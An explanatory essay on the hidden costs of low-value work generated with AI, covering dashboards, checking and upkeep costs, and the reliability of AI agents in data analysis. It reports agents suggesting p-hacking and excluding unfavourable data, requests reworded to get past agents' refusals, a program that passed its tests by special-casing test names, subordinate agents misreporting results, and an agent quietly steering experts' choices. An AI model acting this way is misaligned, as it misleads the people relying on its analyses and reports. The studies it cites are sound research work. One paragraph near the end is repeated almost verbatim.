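# Low-value "side quest" work from generative AI: when cheap analyses and code cost more than they return

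## What side quests are and why AI multiplies them

Generative AI, software that produces text, charts or program code on request, has made many small pieces of work possible with very little effort. As a result, people start work they would once have skipped. For example, a researcher might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision, to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken days. The agent finishes a working dashboard in an afternoon, but it matters little to her project. This example is adapted from one that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used in its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers to explain why time saved and value gained can differ. METR also gives the example of an academic's small website, which might have taken thirty times as long to build without AI but adds little to the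 academic's research.

The dashboard is a side quest, meaning work that someone does mainly because AI has made it easy to produce. It takes much more time than the minutes spent instructing the agent. Someone has to check the result, colleagues have to read it, and somebody has to keep it working when the data or the surrounding software changes. Those hours also displace other work, and economists call the value of the best alternative use of that time its opportunity cost. A side quest may still be worth doing, but it is low-value when its benefits are worth less than the effort it takes and the work it displaces.

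Suppose the researcher spends twenty minutes instructing the agent and two hours checking that the dashboard's figures match her raw data. Four colleagues spend fifteen minutes each clicking through it, and a month later a change in the data format takes up another hour and a half of her time. These invented figures add up to almost five hours, and producing the dashboard took twenty minutes of that. If she would otherwise have spent her share of the time on the experiment her paper depends on, the dashboard has to be worth more than the progress she lost.

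"Side quest" is an informal label from video games, where it means an optional errand off the main story. Programmers apply it to AI work in several senses. Oriol's *AI Agents are turning engineering into a Zelda side-quest simulator* describes opening an editor to fix a bug and, ten minutes later, reviewing AI-generated code and exploring a different design, with the bug still unfixed. The blog post *Where my work moved* applies the term to analyses, and describes letting AI generate more "analysis side quests" than before and throwing more of them away. Others use the phrase fondly, for small projects they take up to learn an unfamiliar programming language. METR has a narrower term, the Cadillac task, for work that people do only because AI made it easy and that is worth far less than the time AI "saved" on it.

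### Wrong, empty and unneeded output

Complaints about AI at work often mix up problems that need different remedies. An AI-written query can return the wrong number. A report can look finished but leave the hard part to the reader, which people now call workslop. A chart can be accurate and well made but useless.

Errors are the most common complaint when people describe how AI wastes their time. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey at JetBrains, a company that makes tools for software developers. Of 67 substantive answers from technical staff about how they had lost time with coding agents, 49% described output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or of low quality. Another 18% described the effort of verifying output. The survey probably understates the time lost to side quests, because people listing what wasted their time will think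 of a fix that failed before a dashboard that worked.

Tests can catch wrong numbers, but not whether a chart was needed in the first place. Better models make fewer errors but don't by themselves reduce unneeded work. They may even increase it, since people give more extra jobs to an agent they have learned to rely on.

### What agents do, and how code reaches users

A chatbot mainly answers questions, while an agent can also open files, run commands, use other programs, and create or change documents and code. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent, which began as a coding tool and has spread to other work. More than 10% of its users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that the researchers estimated would take an experienced person more than eight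 hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. That figure counts requests whether or not the agent finished the job, but it suggests how large a job people now think of handing over on a whim.

Much of the evidence on side quests comes from software, where each change leaves a record. A programmer saves a set of changes to a project's files as a commit, then submits one or more commits for review as a pull request. A colleague, or sometimes an AI system, reads the pull request and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. Accepted changes merge into the shared code, and the team later makes them available to users in a release, a new version of the program.

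Counts taken at these points are weak evidence of usefulness. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when it adopted its coding agent, Claude Code, across its engineering organisation. A merged dashboard that nobody opens counts the same as a repair to the company's main product.

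### Why cheap production brings in more work

People tend to start a job when they expect its value to justify the effort. If the job takes less effort, they may start work that was not worth doing before. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. In 12.7% of 331 answers, developers described work of this kind, which they could have done all along but had never started.

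One of these developers had a backlog of tedious web portal updates that would have taken about 80 hours by hand. Writing a script to do them would have taken some 30 hours without AI, which the developer could not justify. With AI, it took one hour. The developer would never have spent 80 hours on the updates, so counting those hours as saved would overstate the benefit. The updates were worth less than 30 hours of work. But even if they were worth only three, that would justify the hour spent on the script and a fair amount of checking, so the side quest was very likely worthwhile.

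AI makes it more harmful to overlook the time spent checking, reading and maintaining a piece of work. Suppose a job takes 30 hours to produce and another 3 hours for those tasks. Someone who forgets the 3 hours underestimates the total time by 9%, and makes the wrong choice only about jobs worth between 30 and 33 hours. If AI cuts production to one hour and the other tasks still take three, the same person misses three quarters of the total time, and makes the wrong choice about jobs worth between one and four hours. Most people have far more ideas of that size than ideas worth a working week, so an oversight that used to do little harm now leads to a steady supply of low-value side quests.

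In practice the remaining costs have changed somewhat, but they have not fallen as production costs have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents at Anthropic, where they have spread furthest, did six hours of interactive work for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported from the same company that 80% of delays in Claude sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person.

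In *AI Promised Less Work. I Have Never Worked More*, Ioannou (2026), a technology executive, writes that he used to handle two or three serious tasks a week as an engineer. He now runs several agents in parallel and takes on things that "would not have been worth starting two years ago". Each agent periodically returns a question, a plan or a set of changes for him to read, and each time he has to refocus on a different problem. He finds that he has much more work and that it tires him in a new way, though he does not call the extra work worthless.

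### How much of the work is new

The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of this Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it. Multiplying the two averages gives a crude estimate that about a sixth of all their work was of this kind.

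The staff gave quite different examples: scaling up projects, nice-to-have tools such as interactive data dashboards, useful but tedious documentation and testing, and exploration that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. Another employee described fixing more "papercuts", or small annoyances such as badly structured code. Anthropic searched the transcripts for these and classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as papercut fixes, ranging from terminal shortcuts to tools for displaying performance data. That figure may include some fixes that people would have made anyway.

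The 27% figure comes from question 17 of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, in which staff estimated the share of their current work with Claude that "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". They chose one of five 20-point bands, starting at 0–20%. If Anthropic scored each band at its midpoint, an employee whose true share was zero still counted as 10%.

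More importantly, the form has no question about whether the extra work was worth doing. The closest questions cover time spent, productivity and output volume. One example of output volume on the form is "plots made per unit of time", so making more charts in the same time would count as an improvement even if nobody needed them. The new work could include both tests that prevent an expensive failure and dashboards that people open once, and the average does not separate them.

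The 27% figure does not show whether the work was valuable or wasteful. People leave a job undone when it is worth less than the time and effort it would take, and that can be true of a valuable job as well as a nearly worthless one. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing*, a trade-press article, therefore draws an unfounded conclusion when it says the work had been impractical because it took too much time and not because it lacked value.

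The sample also warrants some caution. Respondents gave their names and were telling their employer about its own product. Just over half volunteered after posts in internal chat channels, which probably favoured people with strong views about Claude. The best models available to them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are well behind those of late 2026.

The JetBrains survey is more recent and was anonymous. In 58% of evaluations of coding agents, staff reported taking on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. This figure counts evaluations that mention any such task, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which is a share of work. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a sign of new work "rather than of its value". Of 44 descriptions that technical staff gave of the new work, 36% concerned unfamiliar code or technology, 23% prototypes and experiments, and 20% internal tools.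 When asked about the value of the past week's tasks, 59% named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Only some of this work will bring value later, and a survey about a single week cannot show which.

Examples from METR's own offices show what the doubtful part looks like. In 2026, Thomas Kwa described colleagues generating "barely useful code" that they would not have written by hand. One project acquired a visualiser that maps which of its tasks depend on which others. Someone built a web interface for following long agent runs. Another researcher had a project's entire statistical method redone for one sanity check, a quick test of whether a result is plausible. Kwa argues that this code creates little research progress, though he does not say that any of it was faulty.

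It is hard to establish how little such code is worth. Kwa considers a scenario in which it has 5–20% of the value of normal code, but that range is a guess. He also offers a lower limit. He estimates that most of his colleagues are less than 25 times as fast with AI on these jobs, so a job that takes them an hour with AI would take less than 25 hours by hand. If they still choose to spend that hour on it, the output should be worth at least an hour of their core work. That is at least one twenty-fifth, or 4%, of the value of the core code they could have written in the time the job would have taken by hand.

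The argument assumes that people choose tasks for the value of the result, but Kwa doubts that they always do. He suggests that "vibe coding", describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it, is fun, and that researchers may spend more time on it than their research warrants. Someone who builds a dependency visualiser mostly for fun may well end up below the 4%.

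## Deciding whether an extra piece of work is worth starting

A side quest is worth starting only if its expected benefit exceeds the value of all the time and money it takes. The expected benefit is the chance that the result will change something, multiplied by the value of that change. Suppose a sales manager thinks a dashboard has a one-in-five chance of revealing a pricing mistake, and that correcting the mistake would bring in $2,000. The dashboard's expected benefit is then $400. If she would keep her prices the same whatever it showed, the expected benefit is zero, and the dashboard is not worth building even if it takes little time or money.

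An extra piece of work takes time to check, read and maintain as well as to produce. The person deciding whether to start it should value each hour at what it would be worth in its best other use.

The benefit is usually harder to estimate than the cost, but past behaviour gives a rough ceiling, as it did for the Microsoft developer's web portal updates. A dashboard that nobody would build for $1,600 was probably worth less than that, though it could still be worth $1,500 or $15. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) apply the same reasoning to personal apps in *Formal Uplift*, a technical note for METR. One of the two researchers began building such apps only once AI could produce a working one from a single request.

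### Which costs AI lowers

AI reduces the effort of production most. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a team that logged 35 hours on a project it estimated would have taken professionals 329 hours without AI. The team rated its code writing as about 95% AI-assisted, its debugging as about 80%, and its decisions about the system's overall design as only about 20%. These self-assessed shares measure how much the team relied on AI, which is not quite the same as how much time AI saved.

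Even producing the work with AI is sometimes slow. Bowman, in *Against Vibes*, spent eight hours prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program to convert his grammar descriptions into code. The program passed the tests he had given Claude, partly by treating names from those tests as special cases, but was useless for anything else. He estimates that he could have written the 300 to 400 lines himself in less time. By contrast, when he asked an agent to install a program whose name he had forgotten, the request took one vague sentence, and he recognised the right command as soon as he saw it. Newer models might manage the first job too, but he would still need to check several hundred lines of code instead of one command.

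AI has made some checking easier, since it can write tests as well as code. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that Weber built in three working days without writing any code by hand. In its worst defect, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred automated tests missed this, and a person looking at the screen found it. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so checking was about as easy as it ever is, but it still limited her progress. Some Anthropic staff said they spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, and they generally blamed debugging, cleaning up its code and working out what the code did.

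Upkeep depends on how long the result has to last. An agent can often repair a broken dashboard, but someone has to notice that it is broken and check the repair. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Writing code is cheap now*, argues that good code still takes significantly more effort than code that merely exists, because it has to solve the right problem, handle errors and allow for later changes. A chart that answers one question and is then thrown away needs much less of this work.

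### A dashboard at $100 an hour

Suppose everyone's time is worth $100 an hour. The dashboard is worth $400, but building it by hand would have taken 16 hours, or $1,600, so nobody did. With AI, building it takes half an hour of the manager's time and $5 of computing. The table compares a maintained dashboard that three colleagues use with one that a single colleague reads once.

| Cost | Shared and maintained | Read once |
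|---|---|---|
| Production | $55 (half an hour plus $5) | $55 (half an hour plus $5) |
| Checking | $200 (2 hours) | $50 (half an hour) |
| Colleagues' reading | $150 (three people, half an hour each) | $50 (one person, half an hour) |
| Upkeep | $200 (2 hours) | $0 |
| Full cost | $605 | $155 |
| Gain or loss on a $400 benefit | $205 loss | $245 gain |

The shared dashboard loses money even though production now costs about a thirtieth of what it used to. It would lose money even if production were free, because the other costs come to $550, which is more than it returns. None of the other savings in the table would be enough alone, though dropping upkeep would bring the dashboard within $5 of breaking even. Any two of those savings together would make it profitable.

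Some of these savings may be unsafe or may reduce the benefit. Half an hour of checking is enough if errors are easy to spot or would do little harm. But if a wrong figure could lead the manager to set a bad price, she might lose far more than the $150 she saved. If all three colleagues make the decision together, showing the dashboard to only one of them may not change what they decide.

The answer also changes when the person who checks the work has no spare time. Suppose only one data engineer can check the dashboard, and every hour she spends on it delays repairs worth $600. Half an hour of checking now costs $300, which raises the full cost of the read-once version from $155 to $405, so it is no longer worth building. The shared version needs two hours of checking, which cost $1,200 and bring its total to $1,605, about what it once cost to build the dashboard by hand. The accounts will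 not show these higher costs because the company still pays her $100 an hour.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this shortage will grow, because AI can do more and more work but checking it still takes human attention. If so, the wage will become a worse guide to what an hour of checking costs.

### Attention and the Jevons effect

In a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on its recipients. Simon suggested to friends that they work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

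*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes another of Simon's examples. A foreign office's teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches at busy times, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, or the foreign minister, could deal with the extra messages. A company that gives every analyst an agent can make the same mistake.

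Simon proposed testing whether any new computer or department absorbs more information than it produces, because otherwise it won't reduce the demand on other people's attention. An agent that reads 500 customer complaints and picks out the two that need an answer would pass this test, but one that turns a spreadsheet into twelve charts would fail.

The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, thought that Simon wanted to discard too much. He argued that organisations need some memory and duplication, or they lose information that later turns out to matter. Simon allowed that the newspaper might be worth the time it took to read. Reading time is therefore only one factor in the decision.

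Making analyses and code easier to produce also increases the amount there is to read. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the underlying effect in *The Coal Question* (1865), arguing that more efficient engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Thomas Savery's early steam engine needed so much coal that it was too expensive to run, so it burned none. When Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron.

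AI has greatly reduced the time needed to produce a dashboard, but not the time needed to check, read and maintain it. Suppose a team used to build one dashboard a year by hand, spending 16 hours on production and 5.5 on checking, reading and upkeep. With AI, it builds ten a year. Total production time falls to five hours, but the time for everything else rises to 55. Someone who looks only at production will see a saving of 11 hours, but the team works 38.5 more hours overall.

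People seem to take on more work when AI makes it easier. The economist Claes Backman, in *The boring case for AI*, calls this "Jevons paradox in miniature" and compares it to word processors, which made revision easier and led to more drafts of papers. He used AI to build a website where readers of his paper on housing returns can vary the assumptions. Five years earlier, it would have been a figure in an appendix. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan spent eight months studying a technology company with 200 employees. Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that staff took on work that had belonged to others or that might not have been attempted at all. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' finding that people also revived long-deferred tasks because AI could handle them in the background. The study covered only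 one company and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how large the effect is elsewhere.

Lower costs do not automatically lead to much more use. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the idea to automated evaluation, warns against treating it as a law. Use may hardly rise if people have few postponed jobs, or if review costs more than the part that became cheap. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) likewise leaves open whether cheaper production will increase demand for software disproportionately. A team that counted the time needed to read and check ten dashboards before starting would build fewer of them.

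### When extra work pays

Long-neglected repairs are often good candidates for extra work. Walker, in *Thinking about ai productivity again*, describes using AI to make about 50 commands in a program follow the same conventions. He calls this low-value work and says his team would probably never have assigned people to it, and would instead have fixed important commands as problems came up. He thinks it is worth doing now, partly because it set a good pattern before agents added more code. A repair like this is almost certain to change something, so even a small benefit can justify it if the result is quick to check.

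A prototype can be worth building because it settles a question, even if nobody keeps it. The exam-grading application needed a report for students, and Weber had specified checkboxes for each grading criterion. The report met that specification and passed its tests, but it was wrong because students needed feedback they could read. She only realised this when she saw it in use. Two revisions fixed it, each taking a few minutes. Weber and colleagues conclude that when people cannot say in advance what they need, building a version and reacting to it can take less work than specifying it. They add that this took little work here because the person who could judge the result was at the screen.

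A side quest can also be worth doing for what it teaches, but that benefit is easily lost when an agent does the work. Bowman distinguishes tasks where someone needs the finished product from tasks where doing the work is the purpose. For example, a teacher who asks students to program a standard function has no use for another copy of it. Josh Collinsworth, a web developer, concluded from his own AI projects that he had traded chances to learn for what was essentially a pile of junk. Someone who takes up a side quest to learn a database language should write at least some of the queries herself.

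The strongest argument for exploration is that it occasionally leads to a large gain. One change to how Bing, Microsoft's search engine, displayed ad headlines raised its revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. Microsoft did not recognize the idea's value until it ran a test. Most ideas do much less. According to Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments*, Ronny Kohavi, who led experimentation at Bing, reported that only about a third of well-designed experiments at Microsoft improved the measure they targeted.

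Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues worked out when a company should test many ideas quickly instead of a few thoroughly. According to their summary, quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, a few large experiments are best if most of the gain comes from typical ideas. If most of it comes from rare and very large successes, which even a small test can detect, the company should try more ideas. Bing's experiments strongly fitted the pattern of rare successes. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that if extra tests cost nothing, running many more of them is best under a wide range of conditions, even when huge successes are not especially common.

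Side quests are seldom that easy to judge. A search engine measures clicks and revenue automatically, but a person has to look at each prototype and decide whether it is any good. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, it must be worth at least as much as all fifty cost, which is $7,750 at $155 an attempt and $30,250 at $605. Those odds may be reasonable for someone looking for a better product, but they are poor for someone trying to improve a monthly report. Trying more ideas also produces more results that look good by chance.

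The study of Bing also leaves out the motives of the person running the experiment. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) notes that research on such tests has largely ignored the interests of the employees who propose them. An employee who enjoys building prototypes, or whose manager tracks how many they build, may overestimate the chance of a large gain.

### Setting a limit beforehand

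Willison advises people who feel that something isn't worth their time to "fire off a prompt anyway" and look at the result later. He writes that the worst outcome is finding out ten minutes later that the prompt wasn't worth the computing cost. Many ideas are worth the roughly $17 that a ten-minute look costs at $100 an hour.

An extra piece of work is hard to keep to ten minutes. Swizec gives an example in *AI fills my day with busywork*. Someone points out a small flaw. He decides that it isn't worth the team's time, but starts an agent on it and turns to other work. When the agent finishes, he has to remember what the job was, reread the conversation and look through the code, so the flaw takes up his attention anyway.

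Kent Beck, a programmer who is enthusiastic about quick analysis, suggests spending five minutes to find out whether the next hour is worthwhile, then using that hour to find out whether to spend a day. He once spent most of a day analyzing companies' staff numbers and revenue, and he hesitated to do anything similar more than once a month. Later he asked Claude how halving its engineering staff would affect a technology company's accounts. The answer took a minute and was "shallow & flawed", but it was good enough for him to decide whether to investigate further.

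Taking a quick look first can save a lot of money. Suppose someone has ten ideas for shared dashboards like the one above, spends ten minutes looking at each, and builds only one. The ten looks cost about $167 and the dashboard costs $605, for a total of about $770, compared with $6,050 for building all ten. The saving is real only if the person can tell good ideas from bad ones in a quick look. Beck offers his rule as practical advice, without a trial to support it.

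A person needs to set the limit before starting, because each further step looks small once the work is under way. Suppose she thinks one more five-minute prompt has an even chance of finishing a $400 dashboard. Paying about $8 for an even chance of $400 seems an obvious bargain. After six failures she may still think the next prompt has an even chance, although the failures are evidence that it is lower. Bowman's eight hours could easily have built up this way, and a one-hour limit would have saved him seven of them.

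People also overrun because building is enjoyable. In *Some Days I Hate My Coding Agents*, Markus Eisele (2026) uses the term "creation high" for the excitement of discovering that an idea has become possible. He built three systems for sorting software bug reports. All of them ran, but none gave useful results consistently enough for his purpose. He found it easier to think of another thing to build than to take the time to understand what the experiment had taught him. Collinsworth recognised that he wanted to "play AI, like a video game", for the feeling of getting things done very fast.

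How the work feels during prompting is a poor guide to whether it is going well. Ye told Counts that employees described momentum and new ability while prompting, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. They also lost some natural stopping points because they sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening.

A useful limit covers checking the work as well as producing it, and includes a condition for stopping early. Before opening the agent, the sales manager might write down that she wants to know whether discounts in one region are too high, and that she will spend at most an hour finding out. She could decide to stop if the chart's total still doesn't match the accounts after two attempts. She should also stop once she has her answer, though it will be tempting to add filters and a second page.

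If the hour runs out and she wants to continue, she can make a new decision with a new limit. She should compare the expected benefit with the time and effort still needed, leaving out the hour she has already spent. But she should take account of what happened in that hour. If her attempts failed, she should usually lower her estimate of the chance of success.

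## Choosing among extra charts, queries and hypotheses

A sales manager who keeps to her one-hour limit can still have an agent chart whether discounts raised sales in each of 20 regions. Suppose the discounts made no difference anywhere. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Each region therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, a significant result where there is no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 regions avoid one is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one chart shows an effect that doesn't exist.

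If she believes that chart, she is worse informed than she was an hour earlier. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each region has to pass at 0.25% and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. But making this correction requires knowing how many tests were run, and a colleague who receives only the one striking chart doesn't know about the other 19.

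An agent may run a search like this when the request is vague. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gave Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, was 0.019. Even ten variables make 45 pairs, and if no real relationships existed, 45 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low 58% of the time. The agent did mention that it had run all the comparisons, so a careful reader could discount the finding.

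Other cases are harder to spot. *A vision of AI for data work*, an essay by a data scientist, describes a product manager who wanted a breakdown of an experiment's results that her company's testing platform didn't support. Claude wrote a query several hundred lines long and calculated a p-value for each subgroup, without correcting for the number of subgroups. The write-up sounded confident, but the query looked wrong on a quick skim. The essay notes that engineers have code review to stop bad code, while data scientists have no equivalent check for bad analyses. It recommends using AI to add the missing breakdown to the platform, so that everyone can use the same checked calculation.

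### How long shots dilute a list of findings

Most searches include some ideas that are true. Suppose a research team has 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Its tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect a true effect 80% of the time, so 8 of the 10 pass. About 4.5 of the 90 false ones pass too. Of the 12.5 positive results, 64% are real. (The match with the 64% above is a coincidence.)

The team then asks an agent for 900 more hypotheses, of which only nine (1%) are true. Testing them adds about 7 true positives and 45 false ones. The combined list has about 15 true findings, nearly twice as many as before, but it also has 49 false ones, so only 24% of its positives are real. Keeping separate lists would avoid some of this damage, because 64% of the positives from the original 100 hypotheses are real, compared with 14% of those from the new 900.

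Suppose two hours of follow-up can establish whether a positive result is real. At first the team spent 25 hours on follow-up and confirmed 8 findings, or about 3 hours each. The new positives take another 104 hours and yield about 7 findings, or about 14 hours each. The average over all 1,000 hypotheses is 8.5 hours per finding, which understates the time needed for each extra one. Under the full-cost rule, the extra hypotheses are worth testing only if a true finding is worth more than the 14 hours someone spends on follow-up. A finding may be worth that much in drug research, but hardly in a monthly sales report.

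The team can do much better by ranking the hypotheses before testing any. For example, someone who knows the field might pick the most promising 100 of the 900 and include six of the nine true ones. Alternatively, the team could test all 900 but require a p-value below 0.5%. With the same data, that stricter threshold would reduce power from 80% to about 50%.

| Hypotheses tested | True positives | False positives | Share real | Follow-up per true finding |
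|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% | 3.1 hours |
| All 900 extra | 7.2 | 44.6 | 14% | 14.4 hours |
| Best 100 of the extra 900 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 51% | 4.0 hours |
| All 900 extra, at 0.5% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% | 4.0 hours |

Ranking the hypotheses at a minute each adds 15 hours, which raises the time per true finding to about 7 hours, still half of what it would be without ranking. Testing the 800 rejected hypotheses too would yield another 2.4 findings, at 35 hours of follow-up each. The benefit depends on how good the ranking is. If it is no better than chance, the chosen 100 will contain only one true hypothesis and the 15 hours are wasted. An agent could do the ranking, though in *rTaste* (2026) agents did less well at judging the experiments they had proposed.

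These figures assume that each hypothesis is tested once. If an analyst tests a false hypothesis in five independent ways, there is a 23% chance that it will pass at least one test.

### One dataset, many answers

Most datasets can be analyzed in far more than five ways. An analyst has to decide which records to leave out, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for, and each decision may have several defensible answers. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not.

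AI agents vary similarly. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had agents repeat the red-card analysis, and 86% of their analyses concluded "yes", compared with 76% of the human ones. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human ones were more evenly spread. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one task and also found that they could reach different conclusions from the same data. It recommends running the same analysis many times, though its models had no chance to correct their code after the first attempt.

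Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 research teams had already analysed. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones, and in most runs the agent concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. An honest analyst who runs an agent once will therefore often get a reasonable answer, but someone who wants a particular answer can choose from the many models the agent fits.

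### When agents search for the wanted result

Trying analyses until one gives the desired result is called p-hacking. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes p-hacking with an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. One person asked it for any seven-day period with a significant effect, and a four-week test contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods. Another asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The paper cites work by Asher and colleagues in which rewording a request like this got past agents' refusals to p-hack. The team behind the system now audits completed sessions for such searches, but the paper does not report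 how common they were.

Explicit requests also have a large effect on results in controlled experiments. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. They varied the agents' instructions, from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Between those extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference on its own. An AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those with instructions to seek confirmation. The rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it.

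Alizadeh and colleagues found that the instructions in a request can change the conclusion while barely changing the estimates. With neutral instructions, Claude Code declared the immigration hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs. When they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it did so in 18 of 20. Claude Code based its conclusion on a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant, in half of the neutral runs but only 2 of the 20 steered runs. The steering affected Codex much less, increasing its supportive runs from 3 to 5.

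It is less clear what happens when nobody asks for a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. On the immigration data, agents given a pro-immigration belief tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while those given the opposite belief tended to find that immigration lowered it. The gap between the two groups' findings was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who held those views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that there was no relationship to find.

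In the logs, the two groups' first-round results were nearly identical. They diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and the choice of a final model widened the gap. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they saw. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration belief and saw no clear shift in estimates or conclusions. Their result may differ from that of Miao and colleagues because Miao and colleagues required 100 models and looked at the one each agent picked. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from every model in a run, which would hide a biased pick.

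The labels on a dataset can change what an agent concludes from it. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran four agents 1,800 times on invented datasets, keeping the numbers the same and changing only what they were supposed to describe. In one task, the agents had to decide whether alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "X" caused throat cancer. They found a causal effect most often when the label was alcohol, which they had earlier judged the most likely cause, and least often when it was vaccination. The differences shrank when the task left the agents less room to choose. Yang notes that using prior knowledge can be reasonable, but someone who asks what the data show may not realise that the answer also depends on what the agent already believed.

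*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) offers counter-evidence from two research projects carried out by agents. A review of the agents' logs and code found no sign of p-hacking or cherry-picking, although 7 of the 11 people asked thought the agents would do one or the other. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported something, and the supervising agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. Two projects are too few to show how often agents behave this way.

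A review of the agents' logs and code found no sign of it. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five cases in which a subordinate agent misreported something. Two projects are too few to show how often this holds.

Leaving the final choices to a person may not help much. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an agent. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices.

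### How researchers check the code

A result can also mislead because the code behind it is wrong. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly from researchers at American universities. Each respondent described one programming task they had used AI for and how they had judged the output. About half (49.2%) described one checking strategy, 34.8% described two, and 8.9% described three or more.

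The most common checking strategy was to run the code, which 52.8% mentioned. Only 22.5% said they had inspected its output, other than charts, and 19.4% said they had read the code. Just 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% mentioned review by another person. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but not whether it counted some customers twice. People who made charts mostly checked them by eye, and one called a chart "literally visually validated", but a chart drawn from the wrong rows can still look right.

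Respondents' confidence in their checking rose with how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could do the task without it. It was unrelated to which strategies they reported, or how many. More experienced programmers were more confident but did not report more checks. The accounts probably leave out some checks that respondents thought too obvious to mention, and most respondents used ChatGPT as it was in mid-2025. Some were careful; one, for example, first ran the code on two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out.

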